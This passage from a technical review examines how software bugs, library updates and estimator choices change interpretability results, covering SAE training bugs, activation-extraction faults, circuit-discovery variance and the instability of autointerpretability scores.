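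$$\tfrac{1}{2}x\left(1 + \tanh\left[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\left(x + 0.044715\,x^3\right)\right]\right).$$

Another common version is $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For an input of −2, GPT-2's formula gives −0.045 and this one gives −0.064. OpenAI did not specify which implementation the team had used.

For GPT-2 small, OpenAI published how far the activations were from their correct values:

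| Percentile | Error |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.0090 |
| 90th | 0.0252 |
| 99th | 0.0839 |
| 99.9th | 0.1736 |

The two formulas above differ by at most about 0.02 for the same input. If the team used the logistic version, the larger errors must have built up as each layer passed slightly wrong values to the next. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of these neurons, so if the percentiles cover all of them equally, about 37 are off by more than 0.17 on an average token.

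OpenAI described the model's behaviour as very similar with either implementation. This suggests that the text GPT-2 produces changes little, but it is weaker evidence about individual neurons. If a neuron's strongest activations are around 5, an error of 0.01 will hardly change which passages activate it most, and GPT-4 would probably write the same explanation. If its strongest activations rarely exceed 0.1, the same error could reorder the passages and change both the explanation and its score.

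There is no sign that OpenAI recomputed the explanations or scores. The notice doesn't mention new ones, and the copy from more than a year later doesn't list any. The notice also gives no error sizes for GPT-2 XL, the main model in the paper. The released scores are therefore stale, though many may be nearly right. The lists of strongly connected neurons and tokens should be unaffected, because OpenAI computed them by multiplying GPT-2's weights together, without using GELU. The lists of tokens with the highest average activations do depend on GELU.

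### Ghost grads, with and without the bug

People who copy a training recipe may copy a method whose reported benefit came partly from a bug, as happened with one technique for training SAEs. An SAE feature outputs zero unless its input is positive. A feature that always outputs zero is called dead, and it stays dead because the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. In very large SAEs, more than half the features can die. The usual remedy had been resampling, which gives dead features new weights at intervals during training.

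In the January edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, Anthropic's interpretability team proposed an alternative called ghost grads. At each training step, the program

1. computes the SAE's error $r = h - \hat h$ as usual;
2. runs the SAE again using only the features that have not been active for 2 million tokens, with $e^x$ in place of the usual activation function, so that every dead feature has a positive output and a gradient;
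3. scales their combined output to half the length of $r$;
4. measures the squared distance between this output and $r$, rescales it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and adds it to the loss.

The extra term pushes dead features towards whatever the SAE still fails to reconstruct. Anthropic reported that very few features stayed dead, often none, but that the term roughly doubled the compute needed.

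In the February edition, Anthropic disclosed a bug in its code for ghost grads. The code had marked every feature as dead for the first steps of training, so all of them received the extra gradient. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The team did not explain why, and wrote that they had no great understanding of when or why ghost grads helped. The method had brought a large improvement in one-layer models but little in larger ones. If the January experiments already had the bug, anyone who correctly followed the published description was using a different method from Anthropic's, and possibly a worse one.

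A month later, the team no longer considered ghost grads an improvement. Anthropic reported in March that it had fixed other bugs and made further changes to its training, after which several earlier additions no longer helped much. Notices on the January and February pages now direct readers to the March report for the team's changed view of ghost grads. The original comparison may well have been accurate for the training setup of the time. But when an experiment adds a technique to a flawed setup, part of the measured benefit may come from making up for the flaws.

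Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to replicate the method and found that ghost grads did worse than resampling. The team then multiplied the extra loss by the fraction of features that were dead, after which ghost grads did about as well as resampling. This probably helped because Anthropic's version makes the extra loss as large as the reconstruction error, however few features are dead. If 10 of 25,000 features are dead, Google DeepMind's factor reduces the extra loss to 0.04% of that size. The team saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling.

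Others adopted ghost grads within days of the January note, and one implementation had its own bug. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* announced 12 SAEs for public use, with about 25,000 features each. The next day, a reader pointed out that the code computed $e^{\mathrm{ReLU}(x)}$ instead of $e^x$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a dead feature's input is negative. For an input of −2, $e^x$ and its gradient are both 0.14, but the faulty function gives 1 with a gradient of zero. The extra loss therefore could not adjust the weights that decide when the feature is active.

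The developers had not noticed the bug because the new SAEs had few dead features, as they expected from ghost grads. But they had also cut the number of features from 50,000 to 25,000, and smaller SAEs have fewer dead features anyway. After fixing the bug, they got even fewer dead features. They added corrections to the post, but a later passage still attributes the low number of dead features to ghost grads.

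The 12 SAEs could have been trained better without this bug, but a paper that analyses their features correctly is still correct about them. The bug in OpenAI's data was different because the活 published activations were not GPT-2's true activations. In the SAE for the first layer, 20% of the features, or about 4,900, are dead, and the repaired code might have saved some of them. The bug also undermined the claim that ghost grads explained the low numbers of dead features, since the method could not have been working as intended.

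### A missing square root

By January 2025, Anthropic was using a different remedy for dead features, a small penalty on any feature that fails to activate. The team included it in a detailed training recipe, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) as a starting point for other groups. Because of a misprint, the first version of the recipe gave the wrong limits for the uniform distribution from which the initial decoder weights are drawn. It gave $-1/n$ and $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the activation vector, instead of $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$.

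For $n = 4096$, the correct limit is $1/64$ and the misprinted one is $1/4096$, so the weights start 64 times too small. Each feature's decoder vector has $n$ entries, and if their limits are $\pm a$, its typical length is $a\sqrt{n/3}$. The correct formula gives a length of about 0.58 for any $n$, but the misprint gives about 0.009 for $n = 4096$ and even less for larger $n$. When an SAE reconstructs its own input, the recipe sets the encoder weights to a multiple of the decoder weights, so the encoder weights also start 64 times too small.

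The practical effect may be small. The recipe uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts its steps to the size of the gradients. At the suggested learning rate of 0.0002, a weight that keeps moving in one direction can make up the difference in about 80 steps. It would take an experiment to find out whether the early steps cause lasting damage, such as more dead features. Anthropic corrected the formula in the text and did not report an error in its own code, so its SAEs are presumably fine. The error could affect SAEs trained by readers who copied the formula before the correction.

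A program that follows the misprinted formula runs without raising an error. The recipe also appears to give the wrong dimensions for the decoder. It lists them as $n$ by $o$, the lengths of the input and output vectors, but the decoder has to turn $m$ features into $o$ outputs. This mistake does not do the same harm, because a decoder built with those dimensions raises an error at the first multiplication.

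### Activations missing from the start of a prompt

Researchers often run large models with serving software, which is built to answer many requests quickly. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such program, SGLang, could return incomplete activations in version 0.5.10.post1. The team was using SGLang to extract activations from coding models, to train a classifier that decides which lines of a file or log an agent should keep in its context.

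SGLang gets much of its speed from reusing work. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, SGLang doesn't process that text again. It reuses the stored keys and values, which are the intermediate results that later tokens need. But it doesn't store the activations that a researcher would want, so it returns them only for the newly processed part of the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and SGLang has already processed the first 800. It then returns activation vectors for only the last 200. A script that looks up the 150th token gets the vector for the 950th, and an average over all tokens becomes an average over the last 200. A script that takes the last vector still gets the right one. There is no error message unless the script checks the number of vectors. That number depends on what SGLang processed before, so a prompt can give complete activations the first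 time and incomplete ones when a researcher repeats the run to check it.

Wang and colleagues found two related faults. SGLang splits long prompts into chunks, but it returned activations for only the last chunk and labelled them with the wrong positions. When only some requests in a batch were for activations, the list of results was too short for the batch, which could crash the program. In all three cases, SGLang already had the necessary safeguard for token probabilities, which users request much more often, but not for activations. Interpretability researchers may run into such faults often, since they rely on software features that few others use.

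Wang and colleagues patched their copy of SGLang. To test the changes for batches and chunks, they compared its activations for 48 prompts with those from the standard Transformers library. SGLang returned the right number of vectors for one prompt before the changes and for all 48 afterwards. They tested the fix for repeated text separately by sending a prompt whose beginning SGLang had already processed and checking that it returned the requested activations.

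The values still did not agree perfectly. The median cosine similarity was 0.997, but the lowest was 0.33, which Wang and colleagues attribute to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. That may be right, although 0.33 is very low for rounding alone. The *Contributing* guide for TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, recommends repeating both computations with 64-bit numbers in such cases. If the difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, it was rounding noise, and if it stays the same size, there is a bug.

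### Library updates that changed the numbers

TransformerLens lets researchers read and replace the activations of many language models. Until recently, its developers rewrote each model in the library's own code so the same analysis script would work for all of them. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes any divergence from the original versions as "a latent source of bugs". The release notes contain several examples.

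One of the largest errors involved Llama-2. According to the maintainers' notes for version 1.11.0, reproduced on Safety's *Transformer-lens* page, a fix reduced the errors in the model's logits from around 1 to around 0.0001. In the patching example with Anna and Tom, the effect was a change of 2 in the logit difference, so an error of 1 in a single logit could matter a lot. If both logits are off by the same amount, however, the error cancels out.

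TransformerLens' maintainers corrected the attention scale for Gemma 2 shortly after adding the model, according to the library's *Releases*. A model multiplies its attention scores by this constant before converting them into weights. For example, if the scaled scores for two earlier tokens are 2 and 0, a token gives them 88% and 12% of its attention. Halving the scale changes the split to 73% and 27%. A wrong constant therefore changes the attention patterns that many interpretability papers plot, even if the model still writes fluent text. Version 2.8.0 also added Llama 3.1 with a wrong setting for how the model encodes token positions, which version 2.8.1 corrected.

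Later entries in TransformerLens' *Releases* include another correction to position encoding in Llama models and changes to defaults. The library used to put a marker at the start of every text by default for the Bloom and Qwen families, but stopped for Bloom in version 2.9.0 and for Qwen in 2.11.0. A script that relies on the default therefore gives the model a different input after the update. Judging by ROME's failures and Delisle and Tan's variance measurements, the first token can matter a great deal.

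Users could learn from these notes which models had changed, but apart from the entry on Llama-2, the maintainers rarely gave the size of the error. They also did not list which earlier results to recompute. They could have named the affected versions and the kinds of measurement at risk, even though they could hardly have known every paper that used the library. For version 2.9.0, for instance, they announced "Lot's of accuracy improvements!" and said that a number of models now behaved more like the originals. A reader has to go through the individual code changes to find out more.

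Version 3.0, which Larson announced in April 2026, changes activations on purpose. Its new loader wraps the original model and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas the old loader adjusted them by default. One adjustment subtracted the mean from everything a layer adds to the model's running activations, so an activation vector of (3, 5, 10) would become (−3, −1, 4). The predictions stay the same in a model that already subtracts the mean before each layer uses the vector. But the vector's squared length falls from 134 to 26, and an SAE trained on one version gets unfamiliar inputs from the other.

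This time, Larson explains the change and names a command that restores the old processing. Existing scripts can also keep using the old loader throughout the 3.x versions, so results change only when someone moves a project to the new loader. But the old loader has become riskier to modify because a technical problem currently keeps its full-model tests switched off. The maintainers warn contributors that changes to it are merged with almost no testing at that level.

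To find out whether a fix affects an older paper, a reader needs the exact library version the researchers used. For a result on Llama 3.1, "TransformerLens 2.8" is not specific enough, because the position setting was wrong in 2.8.0 and was corrected in 2.8.1.

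## Experiments on circuits: how far results move when the estimator changes

Two researchers who make different but equally reasonable choices can get different circuits, even when the library version is right, the activations are stored under the right names, and the code works as intended. Three recent studies measured how much the circuits differ, mostly on indirect object identification (IOI), the task from the example with Anna and Tom.

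### How EAP and EAP-IG score a connection

A connection, or edge, runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, counting the separate inputs of each attention head. Patching every connection on 300 pairs of sentences would take about 9.7 million runs of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the version of attribution patching that scores connections, takes 600 forward runs and 300 backward passes for the same pairs.

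For each pair of sentences, the program

1. runs the model on the corrupted sentence and stores the output of every component;
2. does the same for the original, or clean, sentence;
3. computes how sensitive the metric $M$ is to the input of each component, using one backward pass from the clean run;
4. multiplies, for every connection, the change in the sender's output by the receiver's sensitivity.

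For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, with $h_u$ for the output of $u$ and $x_v$ for the input of $v$, the score is

$$s_{\text{EAP}} = \left(h_u^{\text{clean}} - h_u^{\text{corrupt}}\right)^\top \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{clean}}.$$

EAP is still a linear approximation, based on the gradient at the clean sentence alone. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) instead takes the gradient at several points and averages. In its usual form, it blends the clean and corrupted input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) in $m$ different proportions, runs the model on each blend $b_k$, and computes

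$$s_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \left(h_u^{\text{clean}} - h_u^{\text{corrupt}}\right)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{b_k}.$$

Another form blends the intermediate activations instead of the embeddings.

The difference matters most when a component saturates, meaning that beyond some point a stronger activation hardly changes the output. Take the metric

$$M = \frac{h}{1+h} + 0.02\,g,$$

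where patching lowers either $h$ or $g$ from 9 to 1. Patching $h$ lowers the metric by $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $1/(1+h)^2$, which is only 0.01 at $h = 9$, so EAP gives $0.01 \times 8 = 0.08$. The effect of $g$ is linear, and every method gets it right.

| Method | Effect of $h$ | Effect of $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Gradient at the clean value | 0.08 | 0.16 |
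| Average of gradients at 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

EAP ranks $g$ above $h$, so a circuit with room for only one of them would include the wrong one. The averaged gradient ranks them correctly, but its accuracy depends on where the program takes the gradients. With gradients at 3, 5, 7 and 9, the estimate for $h$ is 0.23. With gradients at only the two end points, 1 and 9, it is 1.04.

But EAP-IG isn't always the better approximation. Blending the embeddings changes all the components together, whereas patching changes one connection and leaves the others at their clean values. Suppose the metric is $M = ab$, with both $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching $a$ alone lowers the metric by 1. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which is 1 on the clean sentence, so EAP correctly gives 1. Along the blend, $b$ falls from 1 to 0 and averages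 0.5, so EAP-IG gives 0.5 however many steps it takes.

### Changing only the scoring method

Méloux and colleagues tested how much such differences affect the finished circuit. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Their tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. In every search, they ranked the connections by the absolute value of their scores and took the top 30. If those did not link the input to the output, they took more, up to 2,000.

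They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 16, their index is $16/24 = 0.67$.

Some of their runs on GPT-2 small and IOI differ only in the scoring method, so they show the effect of changing the estimator alone. The reported sizes and overlaps let us calculate how many connections each circuit shares with the one from EAP-IG on embeddings. The last column gives the proportion of inputs on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

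| Scoring method | Connections | Shared | Different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 20 | 20 | 11% |
| Clean and corrupted states only | 19 | 16 | 11% |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 10% |
| EAP-IG, activations | 5 | 1 | 10% |

A paper that used EAP would have reported 12 connections. Switching to EAP-IG on embeddings would remove three of them and add 11 others. Switching to the activation-based version would remove almost all of the original 12.

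Oddly, in the last column, a circuit of five connections reproduces the model's predictions as well as one of 20 that shares only one connection with it. Both may describe the model equally well, or the test may depend very little on which connections are in the circuit. Results from the instruction-tuned Llama model suggest the second explanation. On IOI, five scoring and averaging methods produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections, and all five disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs. That figure changed when the researchers patched the rest of the model differently. With so few connections intact, the score may mostly reflect what happens to everything outside the circuit. Scoring random circuits of the same size would help show whether the choice of connections matters.

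Overlap can also be low because one method keeps fewer connections than the other, even if both point to the same part of the model. In the same Llama model, two runs on Greater-Than gave circuits of 28 and 16 connections with an overlap of 0.571. That is exactly $16/28$, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. Another run gave a circuit of 10 connections, whose overlap with the 28-connection circuit was 0.086, so the two shared only three connections.

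### Noise in the scores

Part of the variation comes from the input sentences. On GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues compared the exact effect of each connection with its EAP score on each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean for the exact effects, but often exceeded the mean for EAP. On IOI, EAP also tended to give smaller average effects than exact patching. Saturation in many components would explain this, though there could be other causes.

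The first version of the paper, from October 2025, presented the work as a variance analysis of EAP-IG, and its list of experiments doesn't include the comparison with exact effects. The revised version, from May 2026, includes that comparison, which changes the explanation for the variation. A connection's importance differs from sentence to sentence, so some of the variation would remain even with a perfect estimator.

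A circuit depends on average scores, which can be precise even when the ratio is below 1. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 300 independent inputs has a standard error of only about 6% of the mean. Noise is mainly a problem near the cut-off, where many connections have similar scores. Suppose two connections have true average scores of 0.10 and 0.11, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 inputs, their averages come out in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 inputs, this almost never happens.

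To see what this does to whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues varied the data in three ways. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original with replacement, so some sentences appear several times and others not at all. They also generated fresh datasets with the same sentence patterns, and had the prompts paraphrased. They did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement task, so their averages for paraphrasing leave it out, and the right-hand column uses only the five combinations of model and task that have all three results.

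| Change to the data | Average overlap, all results | Average overlap, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues infer that individual connections fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. They may be right, but bootstrapping is supposed to imitate the variation between fresh samples, so resampling a dataset should not change a circuit much more than replacing the dataset does. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for the circuits from fresh datasets, which suggests that the two experiments differed in more than the resampling. The paper took its IOI sentences from both an existing dataset and a sentence generator, which could explain the gap.

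The averages also include uninformative results. The circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small overlap perfectly, but in most of the paper's other runs on this task the circuit is a single connection. The Llama circuits for the same task are fairly stable, with bootstrap overlaps of 0.66 and 0.69, but their outputs differ from the model's on at least 75% of inputs. The results for IOI in GPT-2 small are more informative. The bootstrap circuits' outputs differ from the model's on 11% of inputs, and the circuits overlap by 0.67 on average, so even a circuit that passes the usual test can lose several connections when the sample changes.

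Méloux and colleagues also report that circuits are less stable in larger models, but the evidence for this is weak. Under bootstrapping, the IOI overlap is 0.67 for GPT-2 small and below 0.4 for both Llama models. With fresh datasets, however, the overlap is nearly the same for GPT-2 small (0.88) and Llama-3.2-1B (0.86).

The researchers varied several search settings at once on GPT-2 small and got 330 circuits. (The main text gives the task as IOI, but the appendix gives it as Greater-Than.) Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, so the selection was far from random. The connection from the second-to-last MLP block, one of the model's non-attention components, to the output appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. The paper reports that seven connections appeared in over 80% of circuits, but its list contains only four. A claim about one of those four is much safer than a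 claim about the complete circuit.

### How much of this can a few exact measurements repair?

More data reduces the random error in an average score, but it doesn't help if attribution patching underestimates the same component on every prompt, as it would the saturating component above. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, looked for such patterns in the errors. (Luyang Zhang is not the Zhang of the vision-language study.) In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and individual components' errors recurred across sets of prompts.

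The leading correction to the linear approximation is half the metric's second derivative in the direction of the patch. In the example with $h/(1+h)$, adding that correction raises the estimate from 0.08 to 0.144. This is still far from the true value of 0.4 because the curve bends much more sharply near 1 than near 9. The team's method, GUIDED-AP, avoids this problem by measuring some of the errors directly.

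On a single prompt, the program

1. scores all the components with attribution patching;
2. sorts them by the size of their scores into eight equal groups and picks the same number at random from each;
3. patches the chosen components exactly, and takes the median difference between their exact effects and their scores;
4. spends the rest of its budget on exact patching of the components with the largest scores;
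5. adds the median difference to the score of every component it has not measured.

The median keeps a single large error from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors are −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0.3, the median is −0.01 and the mean is 0.052. Shifting hundreds of small scores by 0.052 could add more error than it removes.

The team compared GUIDED-AP with an alternative that uses the same computing time to patch the components with the largest scores and leaves the other scores uncorrected. With 256 exact measurements per layer, GUIDED-AP's average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B was lower than the alternative's by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on completing facts. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B the reductions ranged from 11% to 24%. The random sample was essential. When the team instead corrected the other components using the median error of the largest-scoring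 ones, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and almost doubled on IOI in Gemma.

These gains are mostly for the many components with small effects. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, because both exactly patched the neurons with the largest scores. The correction may therefore add little for someone who only wants to find the few most important neurons, as long as they check the top-scoring ones by exact patching.

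Circuit searches use scores averaged over many prompts. For these averages, GUIDED-AP learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and adds it to the component's average score. Zhang and colleagues tested this on attention heads in two Qwen models. It cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on completing facts, without any exact measurements on the prompts under analysis. Only 13% to 18% of the heads had a correction, so a small group of heads must have caused most of the error. The method did not clearly help on subject-verb agreement, and on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B the error rose by 52%. The program had measured a head only on prompts where its score was large, and its error on those prompts was apparently not typical. The corrected averages also did not clearly do better at finding the ten most important heads.

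The results imply that a circuit built from uncorrected scores can be wrong in a way that a larger sample won't reveal. Even adding the same small correction to every connection's score can change the circuit, because searches often rank connections by absolute value. For example, a shift of −0.02 turns scores of 0.03 and −0.02 into 0.01 and −0.04, which reverses their ranking.

No one knows how many published circuits would change. Zhang and colleagues corrected the effects of single neurons and heads, but did not search for circuits again with the corrected scores. They also caution that accurate individual effects don't guarantee a circuit that works when its parts act together. A limited check of an older circuit would take fairly little compute. For a circuit of 200 connections in GPT-2 small, a researcher could patch only the connections ranked from 100 to 400, where a moderate error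 could move a connection across the cut-off. That takes 301 patched runs per pair of sentences instead of 32,491. This check would miss any connection whose score is far too low, like the saturating one in the example, so it would be sensible to patch a random sample of the rest too.

### Thousands of defensible analyses of one task

Researchers choose more than a scoring method. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together, all on GPT-2 small and IOI, and took every option from a published implementation:

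| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective for scoring the connections | 7 |
| What replaces a removed activation | 7 |
| How to corrupt the sentences | 4 |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold the circuit has to reach | 3 |
| Prompt wording | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Five of the seven replacement methods use corrupted sentences, with four kinds of corruption, and the other two don't, so there are $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ combinations of replacement and corruption. With seven objectives, two wordings and five seeds, this gives 1,540 searches, which Mahale calls cells. One of the objectives crashed in all 220 of its cells because of an error in the library, which Mahale left unchanged. The remaining 1,320 cells, each with four metrics and three thresholds, gave 15,840 complete analyses. No circuit reached the threshold in 8,279 of them, which left 7,561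 analyses with a circuit that did.

Mahale wanted to know whether two analysts would say the same thing about the model, for instance in a regulatory filing. A fixed program therefore turned each circuit into a short statement about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). A flip is a pair of analyses that lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses lead to statement $c$, the flip rate is

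$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The probability that two analyses picked at random disagree was 0.7316, where the maximum with nine possible statements is about 0.89. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is distributed and lies mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it is sparse and lies mainly in the late layers.

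Mahale then calculated how often two analyses disagree (the flip rate) when they make the same choice on one point. Agreeing on the evaluation metric helped most, lowering the flip rate by 0.1377, to 0.5939. Agreeing on the replacement method or the scoring objective lowered it by about 0.03 each, and agreeing on the random seed by less than 0.001. Agreeing only on a scoring objective would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

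Much of the headline figure comes from differences in circuit size. The analyses produced circuits of 10 to 10,000 connections, and 10,000 is almost a third of all the connections in the model. In nearly a quarter of all pairs, one circuit has 10 connections and the other has at least 5,000. Those two circuits will almost inevitably get different statements, because the statement includes the circuit's size. Few researchers would publish the larger circuit as an explanation, so not every combination of options in the grid is defensible, even though each option is.

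When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 0.2746. Randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes had a rate of 0.4230, so the searches do find something real. But the 0.2746 rate is also biased, because it includes circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections. These all received the same statement, as did random circuits of those sizes, because they touch practically every component. Without them, the flip rate for circuits of equal size is about 0.45, which is still high and is probably the most relevant figure for circuits small enough to be useful.

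The surviving analyses are also unevenly spread across metrics. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers when the circuit is removed, yielded a circuit in 99.7% of cases, while sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works on its own, yielded one in only 22%. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving analyses, and a different mix of metrics would give a different flip rate. Mahale reports this imbalance, and has planned but not yet run a replication on another model, Pythia-160m.

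### Unstable estimates or several right answers

Someone might object that a search that returns either of two different circuits has not failed, because both could be correct descriptions. Large networks often do the same thing in more than one place.

More than one circuit can reproduce the same behaviour. Suppose a model gives the right name if component $A$ or component $B$ is active, and both are active on every sentence. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces the behaviour, and so does one with only $B$. Exact patching on unlimited data would not favour either. It would give both components an effect of zero, because the model still gives the right name when only one is patched. A better estimator or more data would not help here, because the question has several answers. They would help with the two connections whose true scores are 0.10 and 0.11, which have one right order that a small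 sample sometimes gets wrong.

Some of the choices in these experiments also change the estimand. A connection may matter when the right name is replaced with another name but not when it is replaced with random noise. Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of such noise in GPT-2 small and got different circuits at different strengths. Each strength defines a different estimand, so a disagreement between the circuits is not an error in either. Mahale's options for replacing activations and corrupting sentences also change the estimand, so the flip rate measures more than the instability of an estimator.

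According to Mahale, the best evidence for the objection comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the inputs while keeping the task the same and found circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. If that were the case in Mahale's grid, the circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences. They were both right or both wrong on 60% of them. But two circuits that are each right 60% of the time would agree on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of sentences even if their successes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement, with 0 meaning agreement at chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015.

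So the circuits in this grid are not interchangeable. This doesn't rule out a set of equally good circuits in the model, because many of the circuits in the grid are not good. Average accuracy was as low as 51% for some circuit sizes. If the test is which of two names gets the higher score, that is no better than guessing, and two circuits that guess will fail on different sentences. Where accuracy reached 95%, pairs of circuits agreed on up to 92% of sentences. Kappa was still below 0.05, but it depends on the few sentences that either circuit got wrong.

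The overlaps between bootstrap circuits in GPT-2 small sometimes fall into separate clusters, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that the search may be switching between a few distinct, valid circuits. The selection rule could also produce this pattern. It adds connections until a path links the input to the output, so a tiny change in one score can determine whether it stops early or adds many more.

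A more direct test would repeat the search on increasingly large samples and compute exact effects for the connections near the cut-off. If the circuits converge, the earlier differences came from the estimator. If the searches settle on different circuits that all reproduce the model's behaviour on new sentences, more than one circuit is valid. A paper's claim that its circuit is sufficient for the task would then still hold, but a claim that the circuit is the mechanism behind the task would not.

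## Experiments on feature and explanation scores

Researchers also use scores to rank methods, for instance to decide which type of SAE finds the most interpretable features. They often compare a new SAE's scores with scores from earlier papers, which may have been computed with a different dataset, prompt or language model. Such a comparison is only informative if the scores depend more on the SAEs than on those choices.

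### Four ways to score an explanation

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for autointerpretability scores. (The website of the machine learning conference ICML 2026 has an entry for the work by van der Ben and colleagues, but doesn't specify whether it was in the main conference or a workshop.) In their standard set-up, a program collects the ten passages on which a feature is most active, each 32 tokens long. A language model, the explainer, reads them and describes in a sentence or two what the feature responds to. A second language model, the scorer, then uses the description in one of four tests:

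- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature will activate. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
- In detection, the scorer has to tell ten passages that activate the feature from ten random ones that don't. If it accepts 6 of the first ten and rejects 7 of the others, the score is the average of 0.6 and 0.7, or 0.65. Chance is 0.5.
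- In fuzzing, the program marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Chance is again 0.5.
- For purity, the scorer judges which passages express the described concept, and the program ranks all the passages by the feature's actual activation. The score is high if the passages with the concept are at the top. If they are first and third out of three, for example, it is the average of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83.

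In OpenAI's original simulation score, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. Van der Ben and colleagues use the same name and describe their score in the same way, but their printed prompt has the scorer give only one number per passage. If their program used that prompt, their correlations come from a small set of passages and aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

### Scoring the same features again

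The experiments used 100 to 267 features per condition, taken from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They varied the text collection (four collections), the sample of passages (five random draws of ten from the 100 most activating), the explainer (two explainers), and the wording of each explanation (three paraphrases). They also compared three types of SAE.

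To measure how well a feature's scores agree across conditions, they used the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and the second term in the denominator is the variance of a single feature's scores when the pipeline changes. A value of 1 means each feature always gets the same score. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The table gives the result for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

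| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly affects the scores, except in fuzzing, but drawing new passages changes them so much that a feature's old score barely predicts its new one. For one feature in Pythia-160M, the explainer wrote nearly the same explanation in all five draws, and the detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Checking that the explanations agreed would therefore not have revealed how much the simulation score varied.

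Low agreement between text collections is easier to defend. A feature that responds to Python code should score differently on GitHub files and on Wikipedia, because the choice of text is part of the estimand. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, where that explanation works less well because both consist largely of general web text.

van der Ben and colleagues then estimated how much of the variance came from each source. The type of SAE accounted for 0% to 3% in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and for 15% in detection on Apertus-8B. The four pipeline choices made up the rest. These percentages add up to about 100 without the differences between individual features, so they are shares of the variance from the five sources and not of all the variation in the scores. The main text also disagrees with the full table in places. For simulation on Pythia-160M,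 it attributes 59% to the random draw, where the table has 50%.

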